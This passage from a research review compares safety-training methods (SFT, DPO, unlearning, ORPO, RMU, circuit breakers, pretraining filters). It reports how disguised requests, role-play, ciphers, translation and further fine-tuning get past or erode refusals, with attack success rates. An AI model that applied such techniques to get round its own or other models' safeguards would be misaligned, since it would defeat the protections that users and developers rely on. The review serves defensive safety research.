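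A grammar with random choices generates the passages, and some of its branches are mostly safe while others are mostly unsafe. The safety training uses ten tasks. Two are unsafe for every passage, two for none, and six only for passages from the unsafe branches. Each input combines a passage with two tasks, and it counts as unsafe when both tasks are unsafe for that passage. For most tasks, the model therefore has to consider the task and the passage together.

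The researchers taught this language to a model of about 3 million parameters and then gave it safety training with SFT, DPO or unlearning. Their unlearning loss is

L = SFT loss on the preferred answer − γ × SFT loss on the rejected answer

The preferred answer refuses if the input is unsafe and carries out the tasks if it is safe. The rejected answer does the opposite, so this loss also penalizes needless refusals. Unlearning is SFT plus gradient ascent on the rejected answer, so comparing it with SFT alone gives an unusually direct measure of what a penalty adds.

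Jain and colleagues tested three disguises. The first combines a safe task with an unsafe one, much as a jailbreak can attach a harmless instruction to a harmful request. The second mixes safe and unsafe material in the passage. The third replaces a task name from the safety data with one that was missing from it but has the same effect, like making the same request in another language. The table shows how accurately the models carried out these disguised tasks, so lower numbers are safer. The results are for models trained at the higher of the two learning rates they tried.

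| Training | Plain unsafe inputs refused | Safe and unsafe task combined | Mixed passage | New name for a known task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The three methods look the same on plain unsafe inputs. On combined tasks, adding the penalty to SFT reduced the model's accuracy from 88.1% to 27.1%. At a tenth of the learning rate, accuracy was 92.5% with SFT, 56.1% with DPO and 51.2% with unlearning, so the learning rate mattered as well as the loss.

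None of the methods worked when a known task had a new name. Only the token differed, so on this test all three models had learned a form of words rather than a concept.

This result also seems to conflict with the main argument for penalizing answers, which is that a harmful answer stays much the same however the user words the request. When a request used the new name, the model still gave the kind of answer that training had penalized. But safe and unsafe answers in this artificial language are strings of the same tokens, so it is hard to tell from an answer alone whether it is harmful. Real instructions for making a weapon are often recognizable without the request. A large model trained on translated text is also probably more likely than this tiny one to represent two names for the same thing similarly. The experiment may therefore understate how well a penalty transfers in real models.

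### The small weight change that disguised inputs escape

All three methods changed the model in a similar way. Jain and colleagues compared the weights of an MLP's first layer before and after safety training. If ΔW is the change and a is the vector entering the layer, then

W_after a = W_before a + ΔW a

ΔW a was close to zero for safe inputs but larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used. Safety training had in effect added a small detector whose signal the rest of the network could turn into a refusal.

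In the simplest case, ΔW a = s × (v · a) × u, where v is the pattern that the detector responds to, u is the direction of its signal and s is its strength. With s = 10, an unsafe input for which v · a is 0.8 produces a signal of 8, while a safe input at 0.02 produces 0.2. A disguised input at 0.05 produces 0.5, which may be too weak to cause a refusal. (These numbers are invented.)

The successful disguises in the experiment worked because their internal activations resembled those of safe inputs, so ΔW added little to them. More effective kinds of disguise had activations that resembled those of safe inputs more closely.

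The methods differed mainly in how strongly they separated safe inputs from unsafe ones. In the deeper layers, activations for the two kinds of input formed clusters that were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. DPO and unlearning also made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in an unsafe input, which should make it harder to find an altered version that gets a harmful response.

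In a further test, the researchers scaled up the weight change from SFT. This made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs, so SFT had changed the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. Part of a penalty's advantage may come from strengthening the same detector, without making it any better at identifying the concept.

Experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3 are consistent with parts of this account. Safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters in the chat models but not in the pretrained versions. Meta hadn't released a version with instruction training but no safety training, so the difference between the chat and pretrained models includes the effects of both kinds of training. The experiments also don't compare SFT, DPO and unlearning.

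### Similar refusal directions, different attack rates

The more recent *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applies several training methods to the same full-size models, the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The methods are SFT, SFT on answers that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which combines imitation with a small penalty on rejected answers.

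The first column of results shows the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The second shows the rate on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which include plain requests and requests disguised in six ways. The last column shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
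| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

All three models resisted attacks better after ORPO than after SFT and also refused fewer safe prompts, so general caution can't explain ORPO's advantage. A model that suppresses a form of words rather than a concept should refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts, so the high refusal rates after SFT suggest that those models relied heavily on wording. Reasoning nearly eliminated these refusals on Gemma but not on the other two models.

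However, the training data were not fully matched. Both versions of SFT used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the researchers used a different set of 11,179 prompts, based on the same source of safety data. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from training on more safety examples.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared how the models represent refusal. For each layer, they calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average hidden vector for 256 harmless prompts from the average for 256 harmful ones. On all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning SFT. In Gemma's later layers, the SFT and ORPO directions had a cosine similarity between 0.72 and 0.8, yet StrongREJECT attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time after SFT and never after ORPO.

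This mismatch is less surprising given how the researchers calculated the refusal direction. They used hidden vectors from prompts, so the direction reflects how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. ORPO's penalty acts on the text of harmful answers, and it could have a large effect there without changing the direction much. Most of ORPO's loss is also ordinary imitation, so some similarity to SFT is expected.

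The researchers also used activation patching to look for the components that cause refusals. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model moved from refusing towards complying. On Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal, with a score of −0.33. The same head scored −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO, where the effects were spread over several MLPs. On Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training.

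The two models were also vulnerable to different kinds of attack. On Llama, role-play prompts succeeded 65% of the time after SFT, while ORPO blocked nearly every attack. Qwen resisted role-play and similar framings but was weaker against altered spelling and ciphers. Even after ORPO, one kind of altered spelling succeeded on 11 of 60 prompts (18.3%), accounting for most of the roughly 16 failures in Qwen's whole StrongREJECT test. The altered spelling changed how the requests looked but not what they meant, which suggests that Qwen's refusals depend somewhat on the form of the text.

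Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models are more vulnerable to role-play and similar framings when a few attention heads control refusal, because these heads are sensitive to wording. That link is only a correlation, and their Gemma results fit it poorly. On Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread the causal effects fairly evenly over the components, yet role-play and similar attacks succeeded about 50–60% of the time after SFT and never after ORPO. They also tried to change refusals by adjusting single attention heads, which did little on Gemma and made Llama's output incoherent. They tested only 60 prompts per kind of attack and describe these results as preliminary.

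### RMU and circuit breakers

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and circuit breakers penalize the model's internal states instead of its words. Let h(x) be the hidden vector at a chosen layer while the model processes a text x, and let h_ref(x) be the same vector in the reference model. RMU's loss is

L = ‖h(harmful) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(ordinary) − h_ref(ordinary)‖²

Here u is a random direction, fixed before training, and c sets the length of the target vector. The first term replaces the model's internal state on harmful text with a meaningless one, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the states on ordinary text unchanged.

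Circuit breakers use a similar loss:

L = a × max(0, cos(h(harmful), h_ref(harmful))) + b × ‖h(ordinary) − h_ref(ordinary)‖

The cosine is 1 when the new state points in the same direction as the old one and 0 when the two are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the state away from its original direction until the two are at a right angle. Both losses have a minimum, so they don't keep changing the model indefinitely, as gradient ascent does.

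Neither loss refers to a particular next token. If a harmful sentence and its paraphrase produce similar hidden vectors, disrupting the vectors for one should disrupt those for the other, even when the sentences share few words. But training directly disrupts only the vectors produced by the example texts the developer chooses, so a harmful text that produces very different vectors could be unaffected. These losses also differ less from ordinary penalties than they seem to, because penalizing words changes the hidden vectors too.

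The earlier test results partly support the view that the model suppresses a concept. In the Tsinghua study, both methods blocked most disguised requests on Llama, and RMU left most harmless uses of alarming words unaffected on Mistral. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers gave Mistral little protection against requests in Malayalam. A method that acts on meaning would be expected to do better, though there is also evidence from toxicity training that effects transfer less well to languages the model has seen little of.

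### Tests that would separate the explanations

Most translation tests change the script, the vocabulary and the model's familiarity with the language at once. Serbian would allow a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Researchers could penalize harmful answers in Latin script and then measure the probability of the same answers in Cyrillic. If the model had learned to suppress the concept, both versions should become much less likely, whereas the Cyrillic version should hardly change if it had learned to suppress only particular tokens. The researchers would first need to check that the model handles both scripts equally well.

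Test answers for new kinds of harm should share no distinctive phrases with the penalized answers. Otherwise, the effect could spread through a shared phrase alone, such as the false ID in the Tsinghua study. Researchers could leave out such phrases and stock openings, then measure how much the probability of the remaining text falls.

A control run should penalize something harmless, such as instructions for repairing furniture. If this made instructions for cooking or gardening less likely to the same degree, the broad effect of penalizing harmful answers would be little evidence that the model suppresses a concept of harm. It might only mean that penalizing some texts easily makes others of the same type less likely.

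The same phrases should also be tested in harmful and harmless passages of similar length and style. XSTest counts refusals, but comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the phrases would show whether the penalty also made them less likely in harmless text. Each of these tests also needs a comparison model trained only by imitation, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

Researchers could test the shared-neuron account directly by copying the activity of the 36 toxic neurons from the DPO-trained mGPT into the original mGPT and measuring how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduces in each language. If it reproduced most of the drop in both Korean and Spanish, the shared neurons would explain the transfer. If it reproduced little, DPO would have to work mainly through other parts of the network, as the later research on anti-toxic neurons suggests it may.

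## How well each kind of safety survives further training

Safety training is rarely the last training a model gets. Companies adapt models to their own tasks, and anyone can continue training a model whose weights are public. If safety training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing the model's capacity for it, as Lee and colleagues found for toxic text in GPT-2, later changes to the weights could unintentionally bring that behaviour back.

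Tests of durability measure different things depending on the data used in the later training. Training on harmless tasks, such as mathematics or ordinary instructions, tests whether safety survives when a customer adapts a model in good faith. A very small amount of unrelated text can't teach a model anything dangerous, so if a dangerous ability returns after training on it, the ability was still in the weights. Training on deliberately harmful data tests whether safety survives an attempt to remove it, although enough of this data could also teach the model new harmful content.

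Further training on harmless data often reduces a model's safety. *GR-SAP* (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics problems, and their harmfulness rose as training went on. Later preference training can have the same effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on ordinary human preferences lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points overall. The drop was 1.6 points on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, but 15.5 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

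### A fair test of durability

To compare the two objectives, researchers would need a starting model with no earlier safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that such models are hard to find, because most public chat models already have safety training that their developers don't fully describe. The researchers would train several versions of the model on the same requests, refusals and harmful answers. One version would only imitate the refusals, and the others would add DPO or NPO. The researchers would adjust the strength of each method until all versions were equally safe and refused about the same number of harmless prompts. They would then give every version the same further training and measure harmfulness at many points during it.

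Two models that refuse every plain request are not necessarily equally safe. In the Tsinghua study, both DPO versions of Llama resisted every plain request, but PAIR succeeded far more often against the one trained with the large β.

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses this test to compare SFT with DPO or NPO. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models with SFT and ORPO, so adding a stage of harmless training to their experiment would come close. The best available evidence is *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave SFT and DPO versions of one model the same kind of harmless training. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared penalties with one another, but measured knowledge instead of harmful answers. Studies that use only SFT or only DPO are weaker evidence for choosing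 between them.

### Why a penalty might last longer, and why it might not

A penalty lowers the probability of the harmful text. Imitating refusals may suppress little beyond the opening of a harmful answer, so later training may only need to change that opening. After a strong penalty, later training would also have to make many tokens in the middle of the answer likely again. Harmless examples don't contain the harmful text, so they can do this only by changing weights that also affect those tokens.

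However, a huge drop in probability gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a harmful token has its own logit and later training teaches the model to imitate it in small steps. Each step raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to 1 for any unlikely token, so the number of steps depends mainly on the token's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). To reach a probability of one half, a token at 2% has to gain 3.9 in log-odds, and a token at two in a hundred billion has to gain 24.6. The rarer token needs only about five times as many steps, even though it starts a billion times less likely.

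Shared weights can further reduce the training needed to undo a penalty. Training on a harmful answer produces the largest gradients on its least likely tokens, and a penalty makes many of its tokens unlikely. If the model suppresses all these tokens through one shared feature, their gradients add up, and a single step can make the whole answer more likely. The weights may still contain the knowledge needed to write it.

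Jain and colleagues found that SFT, DPO and unlearning all changed the MLP weights only slightly in their artificial-language experiments. They didn't continue training the models afterwards, and the size of the original changes alone doesn't show how well the models' safety would survive further training. A direct comparison would measure how far each objective moves the weights, then how strongly the same later examples push them back. None of the studies here reports both measurements for SFT and a penalty.

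### SFT and DPO before harmless training

Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B additional safety training with SFT on 256 refusals, SFT on about 10,000, or DPO. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful HEx-PHI requests that succeeded.

| Added safety training | Before harmless training | After a small harmless set | After a set fifty times larger |
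|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

DPO gave no visible advantage in durability. After further training on the small harmless set, the DPO model was safer than the model with few SFT examples and less safe than the model with many. The two SFT models differed by 26 points, while the DPO model differed from the safer one by only 7. The 7-point gap may be partly noise, because another run with a random sample of the same size gave 63.4% for the safer SFT model.

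The comparison has several weaknesses. SFT used a learning rate twenty times higher than DPO's and more passes over the data. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the two methods used the same requests, and a score of 0% on plain requests doesn't show that the models started out equally safe.

The later training was also unusually destructive. The better SFT model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.1% to 47.2% after the small harmless set and to 27.6% after the large one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few customers would accept such a model. When the researchers used the small set to train only a small add-on, attack success rose to 11.0% instead of 59.6%, and the MMLU score didn't fall. For this model, how the later training changed the weights mattered far more than the difference between SFT and DPO. The researchers report no add-on run for the DPO model.

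### Measuring DPO's losses against the original model

Later training can also erode safety that a model had before the researchers began. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) accounted for this in *When Do Model Internals Help?* by giving the same harmless training to three chat models, both with and without added DPO. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Attack and model | Before harmless training | After |
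|---|---|---|
| AIM jailbreak, original models | 41.1% | 73.5% |
| AIM jailbreak, with DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% |
| Prompts that suppress refusals, original models | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| Prompts that suppress refusals, with DPO | 1.7% | 14.9% |

Most of DPO's safety benefit survived further training. The DPO models' lead over the original models shrank from 38 points to 30 against AIM, and from 27 to 25 against prompts that suppress refusals. DPO's safety looks more fragile if measured by the total drop against AIM, which was 41 points for the DPO models and 32 for the originals.

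By other measures, the original models lost less safety. After further training, the odds of a successful AIM attack rose about 28-fold for the models trained with DPO and fourfold for those without it. When two models start at different levels of safety, which one appears to lose more can depend on the scale used, so a fair test needs models that start equally safe.

Some of the safety benefit that the DPO models lost may have been general caution. Before further training on harmless data, they refused 27.7% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 20.5% for the original models. Afterwards, the rates were 17.5% and 16.9%. Guan and colleagues didn't train an SFT version, so it's unclear whether imitating refusals would have kept more or less of its benefit.

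Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested both objectives in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, but on different models and data. After DPO on existing safety pairs, the share of harmful answers was 0.06% for a Mistral chat model, 7.6% for Vicuna and 66.3% for Alpaca. After the same kind of harmless training, it rose to 75.4% for Mistral, 48.5% for Vicuna and 86.8% for Alpaca. The Mistral model, which started safest, ended less safe than Vicuna, even though all three models had the same objective.

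### Whether the wording of refusals matters

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues suspected that safety fades because models imitate stock refusals. In their SFT experiments, they trained base models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The answers to the harmful requests were fixed refusals, a chat model's usual answers, or explanations of why the particular request was harmful, an approach they call NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets). The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after further training on harmless data.

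| Base model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual answers | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

After further training on harmless data, all three models were safest when they had been trained with NEST, partly because they started out safer. On Qwen and Mistral, safety fell by fewer percentage points in the models that imitated a chat model's usual answers than in the NEST models. On Qwen, it also fell less in the model trained on fixed refusals. The results support using more varied refusals, but they are weaker evidence that a model trained on them loses safety more slowly.

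The researchers argue that a fixed refusal is an outlier, a text to which the original model assigns low probability and that barely depends on the request. In a separate test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. The size of the gradient at the model's output layer was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26.2 for a fixed explanation and 7.3 for answers written for each request.

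Those gradients measure how much training has to change the model to teach the refusal, so they don't tell us how strongly later training on harmless data works against it. The evidence on retention is correlational. Models whose safe answers had a lower perplexity under the original model tended to lose less safety, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting. Across all settings the correlation was 0.28, so perplexity accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

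Changing the training answers helped less with DPO than with SFT. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues picked DPO pairs from the model's own samples, preferring answers that were both safe and informative. After further training on harmless data, this lowered the share of harmful answers by 2 to 4 points compared with the existing pairs. With SFT, replacing fixed refusals with NEST lowered it by 16 to 19 points. The existing DPO pairs didn't use fixed refusals as the preferred answers, so there may have been less to improve.

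Training a model to refuse partway through an answer doesn't ensure that the refusals survive further training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a model trained to refuse after harmful openings. A short period of further training on harmless data cut its refusal rate 100 tokens into a harmful answer from 90% to 10%. In Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues' study, a Mistral model trained on fixed refusals placed after harmful openings gave harmful answers 15.7% of the time before further training and 85.2% afterward. The final rate was almost the same when the fixed refusals were placed at the start of the answer.

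### Knowledge that returned after unrelated training

Łucki and colleagues tested whether a penalty removes dangerous knowledge or only hides it. They used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and focused on the biology questions. They treated the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so a model couldn't lower its score just by refusing.

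The experiments tested DPO, NPO and public RMU versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO training taught the model to prefer refusals over correct answers to hazardous questions. NPO training penalized correct answers and included a retain loss, but used no refusals. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would score 25%.

| Training | Before further training | After a little harmless text | After a few examples of the hazardous material |
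|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain data | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |

After further training on a very small amount of harmless text that didn't contain the tested knowledge, the NPO model had regained about two thirds of its lost accuracy, the DPO model four fifths and the RMU model nine tenths. With more such text, all three recovered fully. The text couldn't have taught the models the missing answers, so most of the knowledge must have remained in their weights.

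NPO lasted longest with both kinds of data, which is the best evidence here that a penalty on harmful text can be more durable than preference training. But it only delayed the recovery. Both methods had also damaged general knowledge, with MMLU scores falling from 58.1% to 52.1% under NPO and 49.7% under DPO. The experiment doesn't include a model that only imitated refusals, and it used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than writing usable instructions.

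Knowledge that is hard to detect inside a model can still be easy to restore. RMU lost its protection fastest, yet when Łucki and colleagues read answers directly from the models' intermediate layers, they got at most 31.8% correct for RMU, compared with 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for DPO.

Part of the reason may be that RMU depended on fewer weights. The researchers traced its suppression to about 0.9% of the model's weights, compared with 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because DPO relied on more weights than NPO but recovered faster.

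### Harmful data and the pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models generally tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on smaller sets of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed.

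The same thing happened with models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't specific to safety. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

In a second experiment, the researchers saved a model at several points during training, then trained each version on answers written by an earlier or later one. In every comparison, the loss was lower when a later version learned an earlier version's answers than the reverse. For safety data, though, the differences were only about 0.0007 to 0.043, and the explanation may just be that earlier answers were easier to predict.

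Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. If a little new data disturbs the model, the change in its fit to each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the safety data, further training would change the model's fit to the safety data a million times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches further.

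However, the theorem considers a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas real fine-tuning happens in sequence and the order matters. The theorem also has no term for the training objective. A model trained with a strong penalty might rebound faster because the penalty moves it further from pretraining, but the main experiments used only SFT and didn't test this.

Guo and colleagues' results also conflict with a simple rule that more safety training makes a model lose more safety in later training. After training on the small harmless set, their model with about 10,000 safety examples was much safer than the one with 256. Ji and colleagues' later data instead contained unsafe answers, which directly oppose the safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) develops the elasticity account and proposes that the strongest pull comes from later examples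 whose answers differ most from what the safety-trained model would write.

### Whether safety depends on too small a part of the model

Guo and colleagues attribute the losses to how safety training connects recognizing harm to refusing. They estimated how sensitive refusals were to small weight changes. After training on the small harmless set, the highest sensitivity in one part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The model still showed signs of refusal in its later layers, but signs of compliance had become stronger.

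Two of their further tests are less informative than they appear. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. But this copy would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred, because almost nothing happens after the last layer except the conversion to token probabilities. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the better SFT model. Qi and colleagues found that a similar opening works on base models that never had safety training, so the drop doesn't prove that the safety training is still intact.

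After training on the small harmless set, a few new safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. This is better evidence that the model had kept something useful, although Guo and colleagues don't report whether so few examples would have been enough to reach 0% the first time. They analyzed the internals of only the SFT version, so we can't tell from their analysis whether DPO creates a more robust connection.

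Other work suggests that further training can weaken safety whichever objective produced it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety, and found that the directions that affect safety also affect other behaviour. It repeated the analysis on a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with DPO and got similar results. If safety can't be separated from other behaviour in the weights, later training can't easily avoid disturbing it.

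In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) report that safety in current models depends heavily on a few thousand neurons, and that fine-tuning with a form of NPO leaves this dependence in place. Their method gradually switches off those neurons during preference training, so that other parts of the model have to take over. It made four models more robust to attacks on individual neurons and to many jailbreaks. Spreading safety over more neurons might also help it survive later training, but this has not been tested for their method, and they exclude deliberately harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they consider.

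### Protecting the opening during later training

Because safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues also proposed a way to protect those tokens during later fine-tuning. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, describe the method, called Constrained SFT. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability under the safe model from before fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT gives every token's gradient a weight of 1, while Constrained SFT uses

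weight = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

This method's weight on a token shrinks as the token becomes more likely, whereas NPO's weight shrinks as the harmful text becomes less likely. The method uses a large β for the first few tokens and a small one afterwards. If a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. A compliant opening that the safe model already uses for harmless requests keeps a weight near 1, so ordinary learning can continue.

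The constraint works regardless of how the model became safe, but it suits imitation better than a penalty. If a model learned only to open with a refusal, most of its safety is in the opening tokens, which the constraint protects. A strong penalty also suppresses text in the middle of an answer, where the small β gives little protection. A larger β throughout would protect the middle too, but would slow the learning of new tasks.

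An and colleagues found that the method becomes less reliable when harmful text in the later training data doesn't come at the start of an answer. Their alternative compares each token's probability under a safe model and an unsafe one. If a token is much more likely under the unsafe model, training on it nearly stops, wherever it appears in the answer.

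## Filtering, labelling or penalizing harmful text during pretraining

Further training can bring harmful behaviour back partly because pretraining put the underlying knowledge and habits into the weights. Developers can also intervene during pretraining by removing undesirable text from the corpus, keeping it with a label, or keeping it and penalizing its tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes filtering as the most common pretraining intervention. Developers may still add safety training afterwards. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and sensitive personal data from the corpus, then running a separate round of SFT and reinforcement learning for safety.

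Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate everything in the corpus. Labelling does the same but marks which kind of text the model is imitating, while a penalty uses an unlikelihood loss to make the unwanted parts less likely instead of imitating them. Refusals play little part in pretraining, because most web pages don't contain a request followed by a refusal.

### One toxic sentence under three treatments

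In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the three treatments by training small models from scratch. To see how the treatments differ, suppose the corpus contains this comment: "The city has moved the rental scooters to the station. Only an idiot would ride one. The new docks open on Monday." A classifier gives the three sentences toxicity probabilities of 0.0005, 0.95 and 0.0005.

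Their filter averages the scores over a document and discards the document if the average is too high. Here the average is about 0.32, so the filter discards the entire comment, including the harmless news about the station and the docks.

In labelling, also called conditional training, the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and then trains the model on all the text in the ordinary way. The model learns to write harmful text, such as insults, but only after the "bad" marker. When using the model later, the developer starts every text with the "good" marker.

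With the penalty, the model trains normally on the first and third sentences, and the unlikelihood loss applies to every token of the second. The loss penalizes the harmless words "Only", "would" and "one" along with "idiot". It may penalize the harmless words more, because unlikelihood lowers a token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.002 and the following "would" 0.6, the loss pushes down the logit of "would" 300 times as strongly.

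### Five objectives and three kinds of unwanted text

Korbak and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained every model on 3.32 billion tokens. They tried to prevent toxic language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and code that breaks Python's style guide. Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of code. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection, and the code from GitHub.

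They also tested two methods from reinforcement learning that change how much each passage counts in training. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a passage's ordinary loss by exp(score / β). Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the model's predicted score from the actual score. Neither worked well. Reward-weighted regression may have done poorly because it still trained the model to imitate toxic text, only less strongly. The toxicity score runs from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so the most toxic sentence had a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for the cleanest.

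The researchers then sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same tools. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. They also measured capability, partly by how much each model's probabilities differed from those of the much larger GPT-3. The table compares the three main treatments.

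| | Conditional training | Filtering | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text in ordinary samples | Least for toxicity and personal data, second for code style | Least for code style, second for the other two | Large reduction for toxicity, small for the other two |
| Unwanted text after adversarial prompts | Among the most robust | Among the most robust | Most robust for toxicity, least for personal data |
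| Capability | Close to standard pretraining on language tests, weaker on code | Furthest from GPT-3 for personal data and code, but matched standard pretraining on one coding measure | Very poor on a reading test after toxicity training, and worst at coding |
| Variety of the samples | Somewhat reduced | Slightly reduced | Preserved, with slightly more repetition |

A language model wrote the adversarial prompts in ten rounds, building each round on the prompts that had worked best. Conditional training kept toxicity and leaks of personal data up to ten times lower than standard pretraining did. But the prompts were still getting more effective after the tenth round under every training objective.

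Unlikelihood's uneven results may arise because the penalty has more effect on text the model already finds probable, as it did with "would". Swear words recur, so they become probable enough for the penalty to reduce them. Any particular stranger's phone number is already improbable, and penalizing it hardly affects the next number. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Why a label did better than a penalty

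Penalizing an undesirable sentence discards the grammar, facts and style the model could have learned from it, and doesn't show the model what to write instead. Labelling the sentence lets the model still learn these things, and the model learns what to write instead from the sentences marked "good".

Suppose, for example, that a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, always followed by "would" or "could". In the 80 harmless sentences, each word follows the phrase 40 times. In the 20 toxic sentences, the next word is always "would". The table shows the probability of "would" that is optimal under each objective, assuming the penalty has the same weight as ordinary training and the model has no other context.

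| Training | Probability of "would" |
|---|---|
| Standard | 60% |
| Filtering out the toxic sentences | 50% |
| Conditional training, after the "good" marker | 50% |
| Unlikelihood on the toxic sentences | 40% |

Conditional training reproduces the harmless sentences exactly, as filtering does, but the model also learns from the 20 toxic ones. The penalty makes a harmless word rarer than it is in harmless text because toxic sentences also use it.

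Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the general idea as conditioning a model on evidence about what people prefer. In symbols,

P(text | good) = P(text) × P(good | text) / P(good)

A labelled model learns the left-hand side directly, so it has a definite distribution to aim for.

The thresholds probably made the overshoot worse. In the toxicity runs, Korbak and colleagues penalized any sentence with a score above 0.00078. A sentence could exceed that and still have a 99.9% probability of being harmless, so they must have penalized a good deal of ordinary writing. The threshold for the "bad" label was even lower, at 0.00056, but the model still learns something from a harmless sentence with the wrong label. With a stricter definition of toxicity, unlikelihood might have damaged the model's reading ability less. The researchers chose these settings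 from several candidates, though, so they had some reason to prefer them.

### Feedback throughout training or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested the usual order, in which feedback comes only after ordinary pretraining. They took standard models that had seen 50% or 90% of the data and used each objective for the remainder, about 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. Both stages are very long for fine-tuning, which took between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget in other work they cite.

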